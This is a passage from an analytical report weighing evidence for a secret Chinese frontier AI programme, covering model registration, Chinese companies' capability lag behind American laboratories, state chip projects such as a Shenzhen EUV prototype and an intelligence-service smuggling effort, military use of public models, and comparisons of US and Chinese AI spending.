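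Local governments have more influence than these ownership figures suggest. Five provinces account for over 80% of the models, and dozens of their cities pay a reward for each filing, typically between 500,000 and 5 million yuan ($71,500 to $715,000). Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, offers up to 50 million yuan for a foundation model. Some companies presumably register models to collect the money, so filings overstate the amount of serious development. Qian sees cities bidding against one another for AI companies and little sign of a central plan.

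The register can't reveal a secret model, because the law doesn't require anyone to register one. It covers services for the public and leaves out military research, companies' internal systems and work abroad. It also lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and a big jump in a known company's ability would not appear. The lack of an entry for a secret model therefore shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether a hidden programme exists. The register can help test a different idea, that the state centrally directs the companies outsiders can see. Qian's findings count against that, although a private owner can still take orders from the state.

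Some models exist outside the register. In October 2025 China's internet regulator told government agencies to keep state secrets out of any AI model not approved for handling them. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk infers from this that approved models exist. They need not be especially capable, since a ministry could meet the rule by running a downloaded DeepSeek model on a closed network.

### How the companies behave

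The conduct of Chinese AI companies is better evidence than official speeches because the companies give up potential income. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* notes that most of them publish the weights of their best models, which makes it hard to earn money from those models. DeepSeek and others also publish their methods, including ways of getting more out of scarce chips, and American laboratories can use these too. A government in a secret race would have good reason to stop companies from publishing this work. Regulators were considering limits on foreign access in July 2026, but by then the companies had been publishing for years.

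The companies also duplicate one another's work. They poach each other's staff and train competing models, and even the food-delivery company Meituan has its own. Zhang couldn't think of a case in which China's big technology companies had cooperated. This rivalry may be good for progress, but it spreads a small supply of chips across many companies, whereas a state that wanted one model to beat America's would concentrate them.

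Leading Chinese developers say they are behind. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Others are more hopeful. In June Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's top model before the end of the year (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*), which still implies that China is behind now. The state press also describes China as catching up, as in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

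DeepSeek reported a smaller gap with American models than US government testing found, whereas a state hiding its strength might tell its companies to sound modest. By the company's own test results, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the best American models in April 2026. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), chose its own tests and estimated eight months. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90%, close to the 96% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished programming test, which no developer could have prepared for, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. DeepSeek seems to have reported the results that flattered it, as companies usually do.

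### The lag behind American models

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Another estimate, from 80,000 Hours, is six and a half months, and some from late 2026 run up to nine. About seven months is therefore a fair central figure for the public models, with perhaps two months' uncertainty either way.

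AI model rankings can change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September because four American companies had released new models. That fall leaves much less reason to suspect the hidden help that the July ranking alone might have suggested.

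The gap also depends on the skill. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers set K3 to attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It also failed all 41 tasks that required taking full control of a program, while the leading American models completed about 20. These results date from the same month as K3's third place. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Zhipu's later GLM-5.3 did better, reaching the level that the leading closed models had attained six to seven months earlier. The public Chinese models have no special strength in hacking, a skill that a security state would prize, which fits the case that they are commercial products.

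Release dates probably make China look closer to the United States than it is. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason, which would bring it to roughly nine months.

The same article offers an explanation for how China can stay so close with so little compute, the puzzle behind the suspicion of a hidden programme. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese laboratories win back about six and a half months by distilling American models. That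 leaves a lead of about six and a half months, almost exactly the lag that testers observe.

This close match deserves limited weight because the think tank had little data on distillation. But even if the estimate is off by a few months, known methods account for most of how close China is to the United States, leaving very little for a secret programme to explain.

### Could a secret laboratory exist alongside the public ones?

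None of this evidence rules out a state laboratory that shares nothing with the companies. If one existed, the companies would still publish, compete with each other and trail the United States as they do now. The state would, however, have to compete with them for researchers and chips.

Finding researchers is the smaller problem. Qian notes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, so a Chinese laboratory can get within months of the frontier with a fairly small team. DeepSeek also showed that China can produce such researchers at home, and a secret laboratory could hire able graduates who are unknown abroad. Luring experienced researchers back from America would be harder. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much. The state could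 pay more, but China could probably staff both commercial and secret laboratories without doing so.

Chips are a much tighter limit, and the Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough estimate of their effect. If a sixteenfold compute advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. A secret laboratory with the same compute as a public one, and the same skill at distillation, would be just as far behind, so the state would have paid for the equivalent of a model it could download free.

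To match the best public American models, the secret laboratory would have to make up another six and a half months. That would take two more doublings, or four times the compute of its public counterpart. The true figure is probably higher, because distillation helps less as the student model's performance approaches the teacher's. Without any distillation, the laboratory would need 16 times the compute. Overtaking the American models would take even more.

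The state could try to take those chips from the companies. By the same arithmetic, a company that lost half its compute would fall back by about three months, and testers would notice if this happened across the industry. Some estimates show the Chinese lag growing in late 2026, but there may be a simpler explanation. American laboratories had just tightened their defences against distillation, and the US government had moved to stop Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips abroad. Those companies would also hardly be renting chips in Malaysia if the state had plenty to spare at home.

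China may well have several small secret laboratories for military work. But a secret laboratory large enough to overtake the companies would need its own supply of advanced chips, several times what a leading Chinese developer can get.

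## The case for an open national drive with secret parts

On the middle view, China pursues advanced AI as an open national goal, mostly with money that outsiders can trace, and keeps some of the supporting work secret. Reporters have found several secret projects of the kind this view predicts. Nearly all are meant to obtain advanced chips or the machines that make them, and nobody has reported one that trains frontier models.

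### How united the national effort is

In an article for the Jamestown Foundation, Matthew Johnson makes the fullest case that China has an open national AI drive. He argues that the "new national system" already joins ministries, laboratories and companies in a single effort to reach AGI. If he is right, Beijing has little need for a separate hidden programme, because companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are already working on the state's project.

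Johnson traces the goal through official documents. China's 2017 national AI plan listed the theory of general AI models among its research aims. At a 2018 Politburo session on AI, Xi Jinping called for disruptive breakthroughs at the frontier. Beijing's city government helped found an AGI institute in 2020, and in 2023 it promised to pool computing power and create open datasets for training large models. In August 2025 the central government's AI+ plan set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

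Johnson's most useful point is that China's leadership expects applications and AGI to support each other. Applications bring growth and public approval now, while frontier research might eventually give China an AGI of its own. Sceptics take AI+ as a sign that Beijing cares more about applications than AGI, but officials can talk a lot about factories and still be seriously interested in AGI.

The evidence that all this amounts to one directed effort is weaker. Johnson accepts that Xi's 2018 speech did not use the term AGI and infers the ambition from its other language. Several of his local examples are contests for applications of "general AI". One in Inner Mongolia drew more than 120 companies in 2023, and another in Anhui offered subsidies to some winners who set up in the province. These sound like ordinary industrial promotion. Johnson also treats the claim by Alibaba's chief executive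 that AGI is a certainty as a sign of the Party's thinking, but an executive's ambitions are weak evidence of the state's.

Some people inside the system deny that it is united. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and the heads of several other chip companies called their equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They complained that public money was going to too many competing efforts and asked for one national programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'*. Executives who want funding have a reason to exaggerate. But self-sufficiency in chips is one of Xi's highest priorities, and if the new national system has not united that industry, it has probably not united the AI laboratories either. Johnson seems right about what Beijing wants but too confident about how well it is organised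 to get it.

### The chipmaking machine in Shenzhen

The best-documented secret project is an attempt to build an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Chipmakers print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto silicon wafers, and light of a shorter wavelength can print finer circuits. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth that of the deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light used in older machines. Factories can make fairly advanced chips with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra exposure adds cost. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, at around $250 million each, and it says it has never sold one to a customer in China.

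In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype chipmaking machine early that year. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. They took parts from older ASML equipment and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries who concealed the final buyer. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's most advanced machine is about the size of a school bus. The engineers failed to match ASML's compact design, so they made theirs much larger to get more power.

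An EUV machine of this type fires a laser at molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. The tin turns into a plasma at about 200,000°C and gives off EUV light, which a series of mirrors focuses. The Shenzhen prototype could produce the light but had not yet made a working chip. Its main weakness was its optics. The German company Carl Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors, each of which takes months to produce, and Chinese institutes have struggled to make anything as precise.

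The Chinese government runs a secret project that aims to build a machine for making chips. People close to it call it China's Manhattan Project, and it resembles the wartime bomb project in secrecy as well as ambition. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and institutes with thousands of engineers, and it keeps its own teams apart so that they don't know what the others are doing. Staff on its chip teams often sleep at work and aren't allowed to go home during the week. One recruit to the project received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus, and inside he met former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases.

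Most of the account comes from two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. More than one person confirmed some important details, including the false identities. Reuters also found supporting documents. Lin Nan, who used to head ASML's work on light sources, now leads a team at a Chinese state institute that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Government papers offered returning chip experts signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000). Together, this is strong evidence that the project exists and reasonable evidence about its progress, although the sources may have overrated the machine because they helped build it or wanted others to fear it.

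In October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed to foreign journalists that China was developing its own EUV equipment, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian news report. He gave no date and did not mention the Shenzhen laboratory.

Progress in 2026 looks modest. In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) described an EUV prototype that had still produced no chips. In October, Langdao Silex, a start-up founded by alumni of a Tsinghua University laboratory, exhibited an EUV light source at a trade fair in Shanghai but did not switch it on. The company claims an output of 15 watts and expects to need another three to five years before it can sell the device. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that an earlier generation of ASML machines had 125 to 150 watts, which was still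 far too little for mass production. ASML also measures the light after mirrors have collected it, while Langdao seems to measure it at the source, so the real difference is larger than these numbers suggest. The exhibit shows that some Chinese EUV work is public.

Forecasts vary widely, partly because they refer to different achievements. The government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* treats 2028 as a target for mass production, which is much harder. Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told the newspaper that China might manage a one-off demonstration but was unlikely to have a machine fit for high-volume manufacturing within the next decade. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips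 in 2019. China should be quicker, since it can copy a design that works and has hired some of the people who know it. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that China still had a "very, very long way to go", according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*. He was speaking to investors and had reason to reassure them, but Ahn's independent view is similar.

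China is also trying to replace the older DUV machines, and part of that work has been nearly as obscure. In July 2026 Reuters identified the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group as the company making the replacements, in a story The Straits Times ran as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. Aishengna has registered capital of 7 billion yuan, but it has no website and has published nothing about its operations. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML makes 130 a year, by James's figures. A UBS analyst put Chinese lithography at roughly the stage ASML had reached in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*.

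If the Shenzhen machine had still made no chips by August 2026, it cannot have contributed to any AI model China had trained by then, in public or in secret. A hidden programme would have had to use foreign chips or the less advanced ones that Chinese factories make with DUV machines.

### The spy agency's chip campaign

Another secret effort is meant to ease the shortage by obtaining foreign chips. In November 2026 Buckley and Barnes reported in The New York Times that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, had created a team to defeat American and allied export controls. The team, which reports directly to him, helps Chinese companies acquire advanced chips and smuggle them into the country. It also collects intelligence on the chip industry and its suppliers. The campaign had been running for at least two years.

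These details come from anonymous serving and former officials in Asia, Europe and the United States. Some of their governments want tighter export controls, and the article appeared just after Washington announced its new rule on data centres abroad, so the officials may have had a reason to talk. But Chen's published writing supports their account of the aim, so only the team and its methods are secret. In April 2026 he called in a Communist Party journal for a deeper "struggle against blockades" and for ways to secure technologies that China could not get by "asking, buying or pleading".

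The Central Science and Technology Commission coordinates the wider push for self-reliance and ranks above the ministries. Its head, Ding Xuexiang, sits on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body. Reuters reports that state media name him as the leader of the chip strategy that includes the Shenzhen project.

The Commission has not published its budget or plans, and if China had a hidden frontier AI programme, the Commission would probably be in charge of it. But most of what has emerged about its work concerns the supply of chips and computing power. In May 2026, Ding toured energy and computing sites around Beijing that were part of a planned national network, and the state news agency reported his visit.

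### Military AI

In the work that outsiders can see, the Chinese army uses the same AI models as everyone else. In October 2025 the Taipei Times published a Reuters review of hundreds of research papers, patents and purchasing records. A dozen army tenders from that year indicated the use of DeepSeek models, and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco unveiled a vehicle that used DeepSeek to carry out support tasks on its own at 50 km/h. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners.

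Nobody outside China has verified the Xi'an result, and a patent or tender doesn't prove that anyone built the product. These documents are better evidence of what military researchers want and what equipment they have. Over two years, the army's National University of Defense Technology and a group of defence-linked universities filed 35 patent applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100, a chip the United States banned from export to China in 2022. They filed 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters could not tell whether the A100s had arrived before the ban. Sunny Cheung, who studied several hundred army tenders for the Jamestown Foundation, found that the army was increasingly using contractors who claimed to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's.

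If the state had a secret model much better than DeepSeek's, the army would be one of the first to use it and would have less reason to seek systems built on a public one. The army's tenders for such systems are therefore evidence against a hidden frontier programme, but the evidence is weak, because tenders are public and the army would hardly advertise for help with its most secret model. The American government says DeepSeek has willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence work. The tenders don't show whether this is true, since anyone can download DeepSeek's models without the company's help.

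Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips, is a more complicated case. Mozur and Satariano reported in November 2026 that its biggest customer and financial backer was Alibaba (*How Nvidia chips came within reach of Chinese military despite restrictions*). 聯合新聞網's *輝達晶片恐供中國軍方使用 紐時揭供應鏈內幕*, a Taiwanese account of the same investigation, says a Megaspeed subsidiary ran the chips in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and Alibaba used them remotely from China.

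Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that Alibaba co-founded in 2017, has ties to the military. Its director, Wang Jian, is a former chief technology officer of Alibaba and advises the army's defence technology university. Some of the lab's scientists study radio bursts from distant galaxies, while others work with the military on subjects such as automated cyberdefence. One researcher who listed the lab as her affiliation wrote a paper with air force academics about simulating an attack on a foreign aircraft carrier group.

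Mozur and Satariano could not establish whether any of Megaspeed's computing power reached the lab. Alibaba calls suggestions that it serves the military "groundless" and is suing the American government over its place on a Pentagon list of companies said to aid China's armed forces. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Introduced Alibaba to Alleged Chinese Spy Alice Huang* reported that American authorities have been investigating the company since 2024 over possible breaches of export controls. American officials have also accused Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, of working with Chinese intelligence. That allegation is unproven, and on 12 November the US attorney general said his department had not concluded whether she was a spy.

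Purchasing records suggest a more direct way Zhejiang Lab could have obtained restricted chips. A state-owned company that sells computing power to the lab advertises access to export-controlled Nvidia chips. The company sought bids for a computing cluster in 2024, when American rules already barred Nvidia from selling chips that powerful to China. These records don't depend on anonymous witnesses, but they don't show what the lab did with the chips.

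Even if investigators prove the link with Megaspeed, the link would show only that a military-linked laboratory rented commercial computing power in Malaysia. It would be foolish to make a hidden frontier programme depend on such a supply. American investigators, working with Singaporean officials, inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to it that month.

### The state's AGI institutes

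The state also has institutes whose declared purpose is to build AGI, and they are among the least secret parts of the effort. One is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), directed by Zhu Songchun. The science and education ministries backed it, with Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners. According to CSET, it has recruited about 30 leading scientists who trained at American and British universities.

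Zhu is also chief scientist of an institute in Wuhan, an inland industrial city. Many Chinese researchers think AI will become general by learning from the real world, and the state is testing that idea there. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei began the first in 2021 to bring AI into the city's factories and laboratories. The second, by Zhu's institute, is a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of artificial people that officials could use to predict the effects of their decisions. Zhu has said that it could also monitor the population's movements.

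The people in charge describe this work at conferences and in press releases, although some of it would alarm Western governments. Hannas and colleagues learned about it from open sources, including websites, newspaper reports and the national science foundation's funding guide. They think the Wuhan project could matter far more than DeepSeek's early work did. So far, though, the Chinese models closest to the best American ones have come from companies.

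Wuhan's computers are also too small for an American-style frontier programme. The city's AI Computing Center had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, and a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. One H100 has a capacity of about one petaflop in the arithmetic generally used to train AI, so the centre had about 400 H100e if its figure refers to the same arithmetic. Wuhan's computing centres were together expected to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, or about 30,000 H100e on the same assumption. American companies were then building single clusters of around 100,000 processors.

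Some state laboratories are more willing than BIGAI to work on very large models. The Wuhan centre hosts Zidong Taichu, a model from the Academy of Sciences and its partners that handles both images and text. It reportedly has 100 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted as a model is trained. The state can therefore train large models of its own, and it has publicised this one since 2021.

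### What the secret projects imply about a hidden programme

The Shenzhen laboratory shows that modern China can and will run a technology project in such secrecy, which removes one objection to the idea of a hidden AI programme. The project has involved thousands of engineers, many more than the research side of a secret AI laboratory would need, so Beijing would know how to organise such a laboratory if it wanted one.

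But the secret projects also show that Beijing is short of advanced chips. It has engineers working under false names on machines that might make such chips around 2030, and it has assigned spies to help companies smuggle the chips that China cannot make today. It would have much less need to do either if it already had enough chips to overtake the American laboratories.

The spies could be supplying a hidden programme, with their help for companies as a cover. Investigators often cannot tell who finally uses a chip, so this is possible. Even then, the programme would depend on smuggled chips and have to compete for them with DeepSeek and Alibaba. The campaign is therefore hard to reconcile with a hidden programme that has all the chips it needs, but it is much weaker evidence against a small one that is as short of chips as everyone else.

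These projects also became known, though some of them took years to do so.

| Project | When it began | When it came out | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV prototype in Shenzhen | Recruitment drive from 2019; prototype finished in early 2025 | December 2025 | People with knowledge of the project; patents and recruitment notices |
| Aishengna's DUV machines | Company founded in August 2023 | July 2026 | An anonymous source; company records |
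| Ministry of State Security's chip team | By late 2024 | November 2026 | Foreign officials |
| Megaspeed's sales to Alibaba | After 2023 | US inquiry from 2024; press reports by November 2026 | Investigators, people close to the deals and Chinese records |

The table contains only projects that came to light, so it can show how leaks happen but not how likely a secret project is to leak. Staff in Shenzhen had orders to let nobody outside know they were there, but people with knowledge of the project were talking to reporters within a year of the prototype's completion. The state also had to recruit abroad, buy foreign parts and register companies, all of which left records. An AI programme that trained its own staff and used Chinese chips would leave fewer traces abroad, but one that relied on Nvidia chips would have to deal with the same kinds of smugglers and middlemen that American investigators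 are already watching.

The argument from the chip shortage will weaken if the Shenzhen project succeeds. Once Chinese factories can make advanced chips in quantity on Chinese machines, the state could supply a secret laboratory without buying from foreign sellers or taking many chips from Chinese companies. People on the project don't expect its first working chips until about 2030.

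## How much China and the United States spend on AI

American companies are on course to spend five to six times as much on AI infrastructure in 2026 as Chinese companies. Other published comparisons range from about 4 to 1 up to 23 to 1. Two serious estimates of China's spending in 2026 differ by $80 billion, mainly because they count different things, so the difference is weak evidence of hidden money.

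### Why the published ratios disagree

The ratio of 23 to 1 comes from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics about the field. The index put private investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Lee in *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Private investment here means money that investors put into AI companies, for example when a venture capital fund buys shares in a start-up. It excludes what companies such as Microsoft and Alibaba spend on their own data centres, which is a larger sum in both countries.

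Most other estimates measure capex. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend about $140 billion in 2026, up from $65 billion in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Moody's expects more than $785 billion from six American companies: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta, Oracle and the AI cloud provider CoreWeave. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, gives almost the same total for China, 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and puts it at 15 to 20% of the American level.

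A research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, estimated the narrowest gap. The team added the cost of training and running AI models to capex and arrived at $220 billion for China and $840 billion for the United States, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*. The table includes two more capex estimates, from the fund manager Capital Group, which Lee cites, and from UBS Securities, which Liu (2025) cites in *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*.

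| Who made the estimate | What it counts | Year | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | Private investment in AI companies | 2025 | $12.4bn | $285.9bn | 23 to 1 |
| UBS Securities | Capex of leading internet companies | 2025 | $57bn | No total given | 10 to 1 |
| Capital Group | Capex of major technology companies | 2026 | $118bn | $791bn | 6.7 to 1 |
| Rhodium Group | AI infrastructure capex, including telecoms companies | 2026 | $139bn | About $800bn | 5.8 to 1 |
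| Moody's | Capex of leading technology companies | 2026 | $140bn | $785bn | 5.6 to 1 |
| China Finance 40 Forum team | Capex plus training and running models | 2026 | $220bn | $840bn | 3.8 to 1 |

The Forum's team puts China's total AI spending $80 billion higher than Moody's does. Training and running models accounts for $60 billion of the difference. The other $20 billion is capex, which the team puts at $160 billion, presumably because it counted spending beyond that of the leading companies Moody's covers.

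The team's estimate of the gap depends heavily on what it counts. When it compared only the capex of major technology companies, China's total was roughly $100 billion, about an eighth of the American level. Adding other Chinese companies' capex lowers the US-to-China ratio to about 5 to 1, and adding the cost of training and running models lowers it to 4 to 1.

That last step probably goes too far. When a laboratory rents a data centre to train a model, the owner has already bought the chips, so adding the rent to capex counts some of the same computing twice. The team's American total is also close to what Moody's and Rhodium expect for capex alone, which suggests that the team added running costs mainly on the Chinese side. A ratio of 5 or 6 to 1 is a better summary for 2026.

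Estimates for 2025 also rise as the definition of spending widens. UBS put the capex of China's leading internet companies at about 400 billion yuan. Researchers at Renmin University in Beijing, who also counted the three big telecoms operators, expected 490 billion, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. Bank of America's analysts thought AI capex in the whole country might reach 700 billion, according to The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*.

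ByteDance is the biggest uncertainty in the Chinese capex totals because it isn't listed on a stock market and so publishes much less about its finances. Rhodium says it surveyed 13 listed firms, including Huawei (which is also unlisted) but not ByteDance. Yet its total of 932 billion yuan seems to include ByteDance, because Rhodium names the company's increased spending plan as the largest contributor to this year's growth. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. At that rate, they would account for less than half of Rhodium's total for the full year, and the telecoms companies and smaller firms in the survey could hardly account for all the rest without ByteDance.

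ByteDance has also sharply raised its spending plans for 2026. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* reported an increase from 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion, or roughly $30 billion. Moody's cites a later figure of up to $70 billion. An estimate based on the older plan would be about $40 billion lower, which could explain why the Forum's estimate for major technology companies is about $100 billion and Moody's is $140 billion.

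These surveys miss some Chinese spending. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that ByteDance rents nearly all its data-centre capacity in China, and that several of the country's largest data-centre landlords have never listed their shares. Rhodium's survey includes GDS and VNET, which are listed in the United States, but these two landlords won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba have placed since 2024. The money other landlords spend on buildings may therefore be missing from the totals. This is ordinary commercial spending on buildings with known tenants, and it would not fund a secret laboratory.

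Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In January 2026 Moody's expected its six American companies to invest $500 billion in data centres that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Data centers will need $3 trillion through 2030, Moody’s says* (2026). By the summer Moody's expected $785 billion. Comparing the January figure for America with the later one for China would give a ratio below 4 to 1 and understate the gap.

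The 23 to 1 ratio is also out of date. Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, more than Stanford's figure for the whole of 2025. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025, and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026, including their stock-market listings and share sales. Those are Rhodium's figures, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *陸拚AI基建 今年豪砸4.4兆 儘管投資強勁仍僅約美國20%*. American fundraising grew too. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone raised about $172 billion in the first quarter, which kept the ratio for that quarter above 10 to 1.

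### Chinese state money

Stanford's figure for China is low partly because it leaves out much of the state's investment. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) points out that the AI Index itself warns of this. Foreign investors have largely left Chinese venture capital, and the state has replaced them. *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (Wang) reports that state-owned capital supplied 82% of new contributions to venture funds in 2024. In April 2026 the national planning agency told Moonshot, ByteDance and another laboratory, StepFun, not to accept American capital without permission, according to Fortune (2026).

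Much of the state's money moves through guidance funds, which central and local governments set up to steer capital into favoured industries. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, puts the funds' investments at $912 billion over a decade across all strategic industries. About 23%, or $210 billion, went to firms with some connection to AI. The researchers counted 1.4 million such firms, so the average was around $150,000. Even if the whole $210 billion had gone to the 9,000 or so firms they identified as AI companies from business registrations, the average would have been about $23 million, whereas leading laboratories now raise billions.

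The $210 billion averages $21 billion a year over ten years. Adding that to Stanford's figure of $12.4 billion for private investment in China would cut the ratio of US to Chinese investment from 23 to 1 to about 9 to 1. This correction is rough because the guidance-fund data end in 2023.

Larger figures for guidance funds include money that investors have promised, whether or not they have paid it in. Wang cites a total of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in commitments by the end of 2024. Excluding funds for public-private infrastructure, commitments come to 6.44 trillion yuan, and the funds' targets come to 10.39 trillion, about 60% more than investors have promised.

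The other state channels need the same care.

| Channel | Headline sum | What the sum represents | Where the money may also appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance funds | $912bn over a decade | Investments in all strategic industries | Start-ups' fundraising |
| National AI fund | 60bn yuan ($8.2bn) | Size of a fund launched in January 2025 | Start-ups' fundraising |
| Bank of China | 1tn yuan over five years | Pledge of finance for the whole AI industry | Borrowers' capex |
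| State telecoms operators | No separate total | Spending and published plans | Rhodium's 932bn yuan |
| National computing network, draft plan | 2tn yuan ($295bn) over five years | Proposed state-led spending | Telecoms operators' capex |
| National computing network, official statement | 4tn yuan in 2026–30 | Forecast of investment, mostly by companies | Capex of nearly every company in the industry |

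The same yuan can be counted in several of these rows. For example, the national AI fund's money in DeepSeek is counted both as the fund's investment and as DeepSeek's fundraising, and it will be counted a third time, as capex, if DeepSeek buys chips with it.

Guidance funds add to the problem by investing through one another. In 2025 the government launched a 100-billion-yuan venture fund that invests in regional funds, which invest in smaller funds, which buy shares in companies. Adding up the capital at each level counts the same money three times. Officials hope the fund will draw a trillion yuan into favoured industries, but most of that would be regional and private money.

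The largest figures are for a planned national computing network. In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on linked data centres. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, and government borrowing would provide most of the money. The figure excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba. Avcioglu (2026) reported in *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* that the total could reach 5 trillion yuan with the power grid included, and that the government had not confirmed the plan.

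On 31 July a spokesman for the planning agency put new direct investment in the computing network at 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030. He attributed the estimate to outside institutions and said that companies would do most of the investing, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家发改委：机构测算“十五五”时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026). The sum averages 800 billion yuan a year, less than the 932 billion that Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend in 2026 alone. It therefore looks like a forecast of largely the same spending and shouldn't be added to company capex. Part of the network is already running. 刘 (2026), in *十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*, reports 60,000 Chinese-made AI chips at a site in Zhengzhou.

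Adding everything up for one year, without removing the overlaps, gives about $340 billion for China. This includes the Forum team's $220 billion, a fifth of the draft network plan ($59 billion), a fifth of the Bank of China's pledge (about $30 billion), an average year of guidance-fund investment in AI ($21 billion) and the whole of the national AI fund ($8 billion). Even with this double counting, the total is only 40% of the team's figure for the United States.

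The state also prefers to spend on chips. The latest phase of its main chip fund has 344 billion yuan, nearly six times as much as the national AI fund. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* finds that the semiconductor industry gets the heaviest state support. Rhodium expects any further increase in state investment to go mostly to chips, with less for frontier laboratories.

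A secret budget would not appear in any of these totals, because analysts build them from accounts, plans and announcements. The difference between the estimates has an ordinary explanation, so it is not evidence of a secret budget. But the totals are too imprecise to rule out a small programme. ByteDance changed its spending plans for a single year by more than $30 billion, Michael Kuiken's upper estimate for an American AGI programme.

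Suppliers' sales are a further check that doesn't depend on what AI companies choose to disclose. InnoLight, a Chinese company, makes optical modules, the parts that carry data between machines in a data centre. According to Lee, its overseas revenue more than tripled to 39.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, while its revenue from mainland China grew by only 7.7% to 2.2 billion. A very large hidden data centre would need many of these parts, and InnoLight's domestic sales show no sign of such an order. This is modest evidence against a hidden programme, because the state could have bought from another supplier.

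### How American companies pay

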